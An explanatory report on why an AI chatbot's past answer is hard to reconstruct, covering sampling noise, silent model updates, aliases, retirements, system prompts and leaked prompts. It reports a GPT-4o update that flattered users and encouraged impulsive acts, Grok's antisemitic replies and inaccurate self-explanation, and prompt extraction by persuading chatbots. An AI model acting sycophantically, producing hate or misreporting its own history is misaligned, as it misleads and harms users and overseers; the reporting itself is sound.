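In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, a typical change was about 0.026. Rounding changes of that size would be very unlikely to turn "safe" into "risky" in the medicine example, where the scores are a full point apart, but they could easily do so if the gap were 0.01. TinyLlama's two texts differed on 59 of 100 maths problems, and 30 of those 59 had an exact tie in BF16 where the texts first differed. Du and colleagues resolved some near-ties by recalculating only the final scores in FP32, which raised the number of problems with identical texts from 41 to 63. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more,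 so the method would probably not help a busy chatbot.

Rounding also matters at ordinary temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that it shifts token probabilities noticeably when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they are close to 0 or 1. Sampling causes far more variation. Reusing a saved seed is meant to remove that variation, but rounding can still change which token is picked. Suppose the seed produces the random number 0.662. At *T* = 1, "safe" covers the range from 0 to 0.665, so the software picks it. If rounding lowers that limit to 0.660, the software picks "risky" with the same seed.

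### Different wording and different advice

Most of the differences so far are in wording. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and the choice between them wouldn't lead to a lawsuit. For the medicine question, the important facts are the kind of answer the user read and any dose or condition attached to it. Exact words matter mainly in disputes about the words themselves, such as whether a chatbot copied a protected text.

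Du and colleagues measured both kinds of difference. When Qwen2.5‑3B wrote programs in the two number formats, only 26.2% of the programs had identical text, but 97.6% had the same outcome when run. The same model was less consistent on maths problems. It got 27% right in one format and 28% in the other, but 19% of the problems switched between right and wrong. Only 2% switched for Llama‑3.2‑3B, which was more accurate. A company could truthfully say that its system's average accuracy had not changed, even though a user might have received a different answer.

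Answers with similar wording can also give different advice. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write exercise plans for the same patients. The plans scored 0.879–0.939 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. But for one patient, the most common exercise frequency appeared in only 35% of the plans. An automated similarity score changes little when two sessions a week become five, and it might change just as little when the word "not" is added to advice about medicines. The same caution applies to the scores in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which were 0.932 for GPT‑5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash on questions about bird flu.

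It is therefore better to define the categories that matter to the dispute before sorting the answers into them. "Safe for most people" and "safe unless you have kidney problems" belong in different categories if the user has a kidney condition, but could reasonably share one if the user's kidneys are healthy.

### How often the substance changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied a substantive difference between answers, whether the model refuses a harmful request. He sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

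A request "flipped" if its answers did not all fall into the same category. On average across the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped over the five seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1. When all 20 answers to each request were compared, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped.

At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge, whose verdict changed even though the five answers were identical. Using fewer categories also lowered the overall flip rate, but it remained substantial. The rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when partial help counted as refusal, and to 17.8% when it counted as compliance.

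Larsen also checked how often a single answer matched the majority verdict from repeated testing, though only for Llama 3.1 8B and with a different judge. The two agreed 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. So one test usually shows a model's most common behaviour, even at temperature 1.

This may seem hard to square with a flip rate of nearly 20%, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. A single answer matches the usual behaviour 90% of the time. Two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and five answers include both kinds with probability

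1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.41

More repetitions produce more flips from the same model, so flip rates are comparable only between studies that used the same number of repetitions. A flip rate also does not show which of the two answers a particular user received.

The variation was concentrated in certain subjects. Among requests that Larsen classed by keyword as about copyright, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Refusals seem to vary most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

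Larsen left open whether larger models behave the same way, and results from 2026 are mixed. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions from real users to several large models, ten times each. The ten answers were consistent in meaning for 97.0% of questions with GPT 5.5, 94.4% with Gemini 3.1 and 92.2% with Claude 4.7. These were ordinary requests for advice, so they resemble the medicine question more than Larsen's harmful requests do. But two highly rated answers from Claude 4.7 contradicted each other on whether the secure web protocol HTTPS guarantees only encryption or also confirms a site's domain.

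Other tasks gave much less stable results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight leading models to choose among fixed options in invented nuclear-policy scenarios, five times each at temperature 1. Models made the same choice all five times for 99% of the prompts about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, but for only 43% of those about escalating a crisis. In 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may have added a little variation, though they found that an option's position had only small effects.

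Open-ended analysis can vary more still. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments. They matched themes by meaning, so that a new phrase for an old theme would not count as a change. If two answers contain *K*₁ and *K*₂ themes and *M* of them match, the difference between them is

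1 − 2*M* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂)

The average was 0.765, which means that two lists of five themes shared only about one. The automatic matching compared only the themes' names, so it may have missed some that were the same, but the rankings were still not dependable.

Model size is therefore a poor guide to how stable a particular answer was. Question difficulty is not a reliable guide either, since *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found less variation on real rare-disease cases than on medical exam questions. If the two medicines have a well-known and dangerous interaction, most users probably got the same warning in March, but the answers may have varied much more if the risk depends on the dose and the patient's kidney function.

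Bagal and colleagues point out that a stable answer can be the same mistake repeated. For reconstruction, a stable mistake is easier to deal with than an occasional one, because nearly everyone who asked the question would have read it.

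## How a model changes while its name stays the same

Random sampling and rounding can change an answer even if the provider leaves its system alone, but the provider probably changed its system between March and June. Providers replace a model's weights, compress them, move them to new hardware and eventually withdraw them, and the name that users and developers see may stay the same throughout much of this process.

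### Aliases and snapshots

A developer selects a model by putting its name in each request. The name gpt‑4o‑2024‑08‑06 identifies a snapshot, so it should lead to the same weights for as long as OpenAI offers it. The shorter name gpt‑4o is an alias, which OpenAI can point at a newer snapshot. Software that uses an alias gets each new version without anyone editing the code, but two identical requests sent three months apart can reach different models.

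The alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an unusually well-documented example. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases behind that one name in about nineteen months:

| Date of release | Version behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2‑0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2‑0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5‑1210 | 16 |
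| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3‑0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1‑Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2‑Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek switched the name deepseek-chat again, to V4‑Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July. If the pharmacy's app had used deepseek-chat, the user's question in March would have gone to V3.2 and the investigator's question in June to V4‑Flash, even though the pharmacy had changed nothing.

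Users need to remember the date more exactly for some periods than for others. "Some time in May 2025" is enough to identify V3‑0324, but "late September 2025" leaves three candidates. The releases also differed in how much they changed. The first release raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 63.9% to 77.6%, while V3.1‑Terminus mainly fixed problems users had reported, such as answers that mixed Chinese and English.

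DeepSeek published a version and a date for each of these updates, so anyone who knows when a request was sent can look up the version that probably answered it.

A model name that contains a version number may not refer to a fixed snapshot. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-v4-flash with one that had gone through new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. The update reached the API but not DeepSeek's own app. In September, the company temporarily routed the same name to V4.1 Flash. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic's identifiers since Claude 4.6 no longer contain a date but still refer to fixed snapshots. An investigator therefore has to check the provider's documentation, preferably a copy from the time of the conversation.

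### Compression, hardware and thinking time

A company can keep the same snapshot but change how it runs it. For example, it can use quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 60 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version needs fewer processors and costs less to run. However, its weights are rounded more coarsely, because 4 bits can represent only 16 different values.

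A company that hosts a model can requantise it without renaming it. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosting services, and only Together AI disclosed the number format it used for each model. It served OpenAI's open model gpt‑oss‑120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq, another host, offered the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Even a switch between two 16-bit formats can change the wording of many answers, so requantisation probably will too, but it is harder to predict whether the advice will change.

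Providers also change hardware, serving software and the time a model spends reasoning. Besides the accidental cut to GPT‑5.2's thinking time in January 2026, OpenAI deliberately lowered the Standard and Light settings on 10 January because users preferred faster responses, and lowered Standard again on 3 February. The current version of the release note covering these changes is dated 4 February, so someone who checked the notes in mid-January may have found no sign that anything had changed.

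Users could notice some of these changes more easily than others:

| Change | What a user might notice | Where an outsider might find a record |
|---|---|---|
| Alias moves to a new snapshot | different tone, length, formatting or refusals | changelog |
| Host requantises the weights | usually nothing | host's model page, in rare cases |
| New hardware or serving software | different speed, or nothing | seldom anywhere public |
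| Less thinking time | faster answers, perhaps worse ones to hard questions | release notes |
| Retirement | a missing menu entry, or requests that fail | retirement notices |

People easily notice a new style, but one person can almost never detect a change in how often a model gives a certain kind of answer. Suppose a model warned about the two medicines in 90% of answers before an update and in 70% after it. A user who asked once before and once after would see a warning followed by a reassurance with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so most users would not see that switch. Without an update, the probability would still be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so some users would suspect a change that had never happened.

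### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT‑4 had become worse. Sceptics thought people were just discovering more of its limitations as they used it more. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provided the best-known evidence that something had changed. It compared the March and June snapshots of both GPT‑4 and its predecessor, GPT‑3.5, on the same questions at a temperature of 0.1.

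One test asked whether a number was prime, for 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT‑4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT‑3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Separating the two kinds of number shows what happened to GPT‑4:

| GPT‑4 snapshot | Primes it got right | Composites it got right |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% |

The June version answered "not prime" to nearly every question. It also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

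The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so GPT-4's accuracy appeared to fall from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American repeated those figures in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique from July 2023, also tested 500 composites. It found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime. The critique's composites had no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues' later set included even numbers and other easy cases, which probably explains why the March version did better on that set.

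The critique also objected to the programming test, in which the share of GPT‑4's answers that ran directly and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which chat apps use to display code blocks, and the automatic judge rejected answers that contained them. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version passed 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version, so its programming had improved. They replied, reasonably, that they had asked for code and nothing else. The added marks would have broken the product of a business that ran the output automatically.

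According to the critique, the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability, meaning what a model can do when prompted well. That is a fair correction to the claim that GPT‑4 had become less intelligent, but it matters less for reconstruction, because a user sees only what the model wrote. Someone who reported in June that GPT‑4 had called 17,077 prime in March would have been right about what the model said, and the number is prime. An investigator who tested the June version would almost certainly have got "no", and could easily have concluded that the user was mistaken.

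Chen and colleagues also measured how much GPT‑3.5's answers varied from ordinary randomness. On about 1,500 opinion-survey questions, roughly 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. When they ran the March version twice, 2.8% of answers changed, and when they ran the June version twice, 7.0% changed, so most of the difference between versions came from the update.

Other results changed much less. GPT‑4's score on 340 questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.1%. Someone investigating a medical dispute therefore can't infer from the answers about primes that the medical answers reversed, or from the similar average scores that a particular answer stayed the same.

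### What providers disclose about their versions

Chen and colleagues could make their comparison because OpenAI offered both snapshots by name. Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (August 2026) examines how far outsiders can trace model versions in general. It scores nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

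The scorecard has 29 questions about matters such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations, with a maximum of 37 points. An answer counted only if an outsider could confirm it from public documents or ordinary API access. The average was 16.4 points, and the scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The separate counts are more useful here than the totals:

| What the provider does | Providers |
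|---|---|
| Exposes dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Maintains a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that developers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Discloses the dated snapshot behind its chat app | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders link an API answer to the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |

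Meeting one of these conditions is often not enough. OpenAI's safety report on GPT‑5 covers gpt‑5‑thinking and gpt‑5‑main, while the API offers gpt‑5‑2025‑08‑07. OpenAI does not say which evaluated system that snapshot corresponds to. An investigator who knows which snapshot produced an answer therefore still cannot be sure that the published test results apply to it. Most changelogs reliably announce new models and prices, but fewer than half of the nine providers document changes in how existing models behave.

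One rater assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them but did not rescore the providers, so how often two raters would have disagreed is unknown. This matters most for the rankings and borderline cases. For example, Anthropic only partly earned its point for naming the evaluated snapshot, because some of its reported figures were the highest across several internal versions. The zeros are more dependable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples and linked every score to a quotation and a date.

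A low score means that outsiders cannot check something, though the company may still have a record of it. OpenAI may know which snapshot answered the medicine question on 3 March, but an investigator would have to get that information from the company, perhaps through a court.

Better identifiers are possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps older deployments available under their labels. If the pharmacy had used such a service and logged the label, the investigator in June could send the question to the same deployment.

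### OpenAI's backend fingerprints

OpenAI's older API returns a short code with each answer, called the system_fingerprint, which is meant to identify the backend configuration that produced the answer. A business might have saved this code in its log. If the codes from March and June differed, that would suggest a change in the backend configuration, but not necessarily in the model itself.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could support such a conclusion. From 11 March to 10 May 2026 they repeatedly sent one fixed prompt under six OpenAI model names, with the same account, temperature 0 and a fixed seed. Two of the names were aliases and four were dated snapshots. They collected 69,600 fingerprints, or 11,600 per name:

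| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt‑4o‑2024‑05‑13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt‑4o‑2024‑11‑20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt‑4o‑2024‑08‑06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt‑4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt‑4.1‑2025‑04‑14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt‑4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the steadiest snapshot had 37 values. If *p*ᵢ is the share of fingerprint *i*, two requests picked at random from those two months have the same fingerprint with probability

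Σ *p*ᵢ² ≤ *p*ₘₐₓ

where *p*ₘₐₓ is the share of the most common one. For the steadiest snapshot this is at most 18.8%, so the two codes would differ at least 81% of the time. An investigator who treated every new code as a new model would raise a false alarm for almost any pair of requests.

A fingerprint can change without the model's behaviour changing, because it depends on more than the weights. A large service runs the same snapshot on many machines, whose hardware or software versions may differ, and can send successive requests to different machines. These differences can alter the rounding in the model's calculations, and so occasionally the wording of an answer, but they would rarely turn a warning into a reassurance. Ristea and Mavroudis regard this variation as noise that any method of detecting model changes has to tolerate. They counted the fingerprints but did not measure whether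 the answers varied with them. OpenAI has never published exactly what the fingerprint covers, so an unchanged fingerprint does not prove unchanged behaviour either.

A fingerprint code in an old log could help identify the snapshot, provided someone had collected codes for each snapshot at the time. The alias gpt‑4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the May or November ones, which matches OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to the August version. This method will be available less often in future, because OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

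### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some versions exist so briefly that nobody outside the company has a chance to test them properly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), makes it possible to work out what users had under the one name:

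| Date in 2025 | GPT‑4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | previous version, with the new one in a small trial |
| Thursday 24 April | a mixture, as the rollout began |
| Friday 25 to Sunday 27 April | new version |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | new version with a revised system prompt |
| Monday 28 to about Tuesday 29 April | a mixture, as OpenAI restored the previous version |
| After the rollback | previous version |

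OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the people in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version anyway.

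The company did not announce the update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its release notes for 25 April listed better decisions about when to save memories and improved problem-solving in science and mathematics, but not a more agreeable personality. A user who read them that weekend would have had little reason to distrust the chatbot's encouragement.

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT on 26 April whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and remembers that it praised the idea. An investigator cannot ask that version the same question today. The GPT‑4o snapshots in OpenAI's API date from 2024. The API also offered the ChatGPT version as chatgpt‑4o‑latest, but that name was another alias. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI had scheduled its removal for 16 February 2026. Tests of a 2024 snapshot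 would probably make the user's story look less likely than it was.

OpenAI's account is better evidence in this case. It confirms that the version in use that day tended to encourage impulsive decisions, which makes the story more plausible but doesn't prove what the chatbot told this person. The exact time also matters, because an answer from Monday evening could have come from the new version with the revised prompt or from the restored version, and only OpenAI's records could show which.

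OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness since its release in May 2024, all under the same name. In June 2025 OpenAI also withdrew a snapshot of another model, o4‑mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more answers with flagged content.

### Retirement and preserved weights

Providers eventually shut down most model versions, on dates that depend on the interface. OpenAI first removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT‑5, then brought it back after some paying users objected. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives 13 February 2026 as the date of its retirement from ChatGPT, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, and 3 April as the date until which business customers could use it in their custom chatbots. Two of its snapshots remain in the API until 14 January 2027.

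An investigator who needs answers from one of those snapshots should collect them before then. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Yet it announced the end of the two GPT‑4o snapshots on 14 October 2026, only three months ahead. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

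A retired model may also still be available from another host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The other host's filters and other settings may differ, but its copy would usually be a closer substitute than a newer model. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it indefinitely.

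A user who returns to an old chat after its model has been retired can be misled about which model is replying. When OpenAI removed GPT‑5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. If GPT‑5.1 Instant had answered the medicine question on 3 March, the user could reopen the chat two weeks later and ask, "Are you sure?" GPT‑5.3 Instant would reply beneath the old answer, and might apologise for it or defend it. That reply would show how the newer model treats the old answer, but it would not be evidence of why the older model wrote it.

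A company can shut a model down without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to keep a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists several concerns about retiring models, including the models' possible welfare and the limits that retirement places on research.

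Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights but warned that it might not outlast the company, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Preserving a model also does not give outsiders access to it. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, remained available as an exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reported that Anthropic had not committed to keeping future models available, because the cost of serving old models grows roughly in proportion to their number.

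Stored weights are valuable in a dispute about a past answer because a court or regulator could ask the company to run them again. They would be most useful if companies kept every update released under a name, even one withdrawn after four days, and recorded when each was in use. A company that saved only the last version of GPT‑4o would not have the version needed to test an answer from 26 April 2025.

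## System prompts and the other parts around the model

A company that stored every model snapshot it released could still fail to rebuild an old answer, because the same weights behave differently with a different system prompt, different memories or search results, or a stricter filter. A company can also edit a prompt much faster than it can train a model. xAI's chatbot Grok is an unusually well-documented example, because xAI twice publicly explained what had gone wrong in the parts around the model.

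### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok replies to users' posts on the social network X, and in May 2025 its replies kept turning to claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say when the change ended or quote the new text. The start time is also uncertain by an hour, because "PST" means standard time and California was on daylight saving time. A reply posted at 3:40 that morning in California could therefore have come before or after the change.

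The person who made the unauthorized change to Grok had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website that records each change as a dated commit. But The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether a Grok reply questioning the Holocaust death toll came from the same change, so outsiders who knew about the change still could not tell which answers it had affected.

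xAI described the July incident in more detail, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot added a set of old instructions to its input. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 PM on 8 July, when xAI disabled the bot. During that time users saw antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without prompting, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI ran tests with parts of the instructions removed and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the other two asked it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. The copy of xAI's statement on *groks instructies* adds that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

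Grok's account posted a different explanation at about the time the bot went offline. PolitiFact reports that it attributed the problem to "an earlier model iteration", which would suggest that xAI had replaced the weights. A chatbot has no reliable information about its own deployment history, so its explanation of an old answer is weak evidence.

That evening the account also announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Anyone who tested Grok after it returned was therefore testing it with a revised prompt and probably a new filter, so a harmless reply would have been poor evidence of how Grok had behaved on the morning of 8 July.

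The GitHub repository was nearly two months old by then, but it did not help outsiders find the cause. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, pointed out in *14 posts tagged "grok"* that the lines xAI blamed never appeared in the repository's history. xAI was updating the repository by hand. Before xAI published its explanation, Willison had suspected a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This was a sensible guess from the public record, but xAI's own tests pointed to other lines.

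Willison also reported that Ian Bicking doubted a prompt edit could be the whole explanation, since a small edit does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Bicking had a good point, but it is consistent with xAI's account. The edit explains why the behaviour started that night, though it may have had such a large effect because of the model's weights.

The repository is more useful for ordinary edits. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) shows two from July 2025. On 12 July xAI added "a fantastic sense of dry humor" to the prompt for its "Ask Grok" feature, and on 15 July it removed or reworded a sentence about not relying on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. An investigator can recover the published text and the date of each change, but not when the change reached users. The files are also templates that software fills in for each request. According to a security researcher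 quoted by Willison, the finished prompt in December 2024 began with the user's name, X handle and location.

xAI also seems to have stopped updating the repository. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, listed the latest commit as six months old. If the user had asked Grok about her medicines on 3 March 2026, the newest published prompt would have dated from about November 2025. xAI may have left its prompts unchanged for those six months, but that seems unlikely, since it had previously changed one twice in a week.

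### What the companies publish

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, compared their disclosures in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chatbots. OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not. Later sources fill in some of the details:

| Company | What it publishes | Main gaps | Latest evidence |
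|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | dated core prompts for the Claude apps, since August 2024 | other versions of the prompt, tool and memory instructions | September 2026 |
| xAI | Grok prompt templates, since May 2025 | the July 2025 lines; apparently everything after November 2025 | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | some prompts for its coding tool Codex CLI | ChatGPT | November 2025 for ChatGPT, April 2026 for Codex |
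| Google | nothing for Gemini | everything | November 2025 |

The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), uses evidence collected up to 3 June. Its standard calls for the actual prompts in deployed systems, with version histories and the reasons behind them. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey, so the Institute had no new answers from the company about whether its repository was current. Willison's *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"* describes the Codex prompts in the table, which are files that the tool inserts at the end of a turn. They would not help reconstruct an answer from ChatGPT.

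Anthropic's archive is the best of these. For example, it has prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 dated 15 October 2025 and 18 January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). If Haiku 4.5 had answered the medicine question on 3 March, the January prompt would be the one to test with.

But it might not be the prompt she had. Anthropic explains on its *System prompts* index page that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it does not publish, and none of the updates apply to the API. An earlier copy of the page had no such notice, so someone who relied on it could easily have assumed that every Claude user had the published text.

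Claude also receives instructions outside the core prompt. Willison found that the published text leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, such as those for searching images and past conversations. When he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, it described detailed rules missing from its published prompt. It attributed them to separate blocks that the software adds depending on which features are on, including blocks for memory and web search. This is again a chatbot's description of itself, but Anthropic's notice about unpublished versions makes it more believable.

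Some of the published edits could affect medical advice. Fable 5.1's prompt has a new instruction to keep "disclaimers and caveats" brief, which might shorten a warning about kidney problems. Another new passage lets Claude describe dangerous interactions of illegal drugs but not give doses or combinations. However, Anthropic introduced these lines together with a new model, so comparing Fable 5 and 5.1 in the app could not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the weights.

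A prompt can also give a model facts that were not in its training data. The Claude Opus 5 prompt quoted by Willison (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Both events happened after the model's training data ended. If someone asked about the suspension through the API, without that notice or a web search, the same weights would probably produce a denial or an admission of ignorance.

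Willison keeps a searchable history of Claude's system prompts, and a program now checks Anthropic's pages daily. The older entries make the versions easy to compare, but Willison back-dated them to match the dates on Anthropic's site, so they are not independent evidence of when Anthropic first used or published each one.

### Leaked prompts as evidence

People also obtain system prompts by persuading chatbots to repeat them, and volunteers collect the results. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 files from four such collections, 31 of which were official Anthropic prompts. For five Claude models they could compare an official prompt with a leaked one. They split each text into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated

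containment = |*O* ∩ *L*| / |*O*|

where *O* is the set of sequences in the official prompt and *L* the set in the leaked one. A containment of 100% would mean that the leak included every official sequence.

| Model | Words in official prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
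| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

The measure is strict because changing one word can break five sequences. The first four leaks are therefore clearly based on real prompts. The low figure for Sonnet 4.6 could mean that the leak came from another date or an unpublished version, or that someone had partly reconstructed it.

The leaked files are five to eight times as long as the official prompts, mostly because they contain instructions for tools, so they may be a fuller record of what reached the model. Part of their text matches the official prompts, but that doesn't show that the other 17,000 or so words are authentic, and a dispute could depend on a sentence among them that was invented.

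Leaks are particularly unreliable as a history of changes. Anthropic added and removed an average of 1,319 words between consecutive official Claude Sonnet prompts. Between consecutive leaked Claude prompts from a similar period, the average was 15,049. Patsakis and colleagues attribute most of this difference to instability in the leaks rather than to Anthropic's edits. If one leak includes the tool instructions and the next omits them, an investigator comparing the two could mistake the omission for a large edit.

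A chatbot can also repeat the wrong prompt. In July 2025 someone extracted what looked like the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4. Willison noted that Heavy might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt instead. A leak is more convincing if several people obtained the same text independently around the date in question, but 341 of the 407 files had no near-duplicate in another collection.

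### Memory, search, routing, filters and rollouts

An outsider usually can't see what an AI model's memory of a user contained at an earlier date, and the user may be able to see only the current version. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that on 10 July 2026 Claude's memory became a set of separate entries that it can update during a conversation. Before that, it was a summary written once a day. If a user asked Claude about her medicines in March, that day's summary might have mentioned her kidney condition. By August she would see a differently organised memory, which might include facts she had mentioned since.

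Web searches add text that neither the user nor the company wrote. Shortly after the July incident, xAI found that because Grok 4 had no surname, it searched the web when users asked for one. The search could return the "MechaHitler" meme, and Grok would then give that as its name. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. An investigator might still find the pages through their links or in a web archive, but could rarely determine which pages a search returned on a particular day, or in what order.

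The subject of a question can affect which model answers it. When users ask Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's safety classifiers send some of the requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Puresource News reported that at least 95% of early sessions involved no such switch. Anthropic still mentions the fallback on its page for Claude Fable 5.2, so outsiders know that the rule exists. But they would need Anthropic's logs to tell whether it applied to a particular conversation, unless the app displayed a notice and the user saved it.

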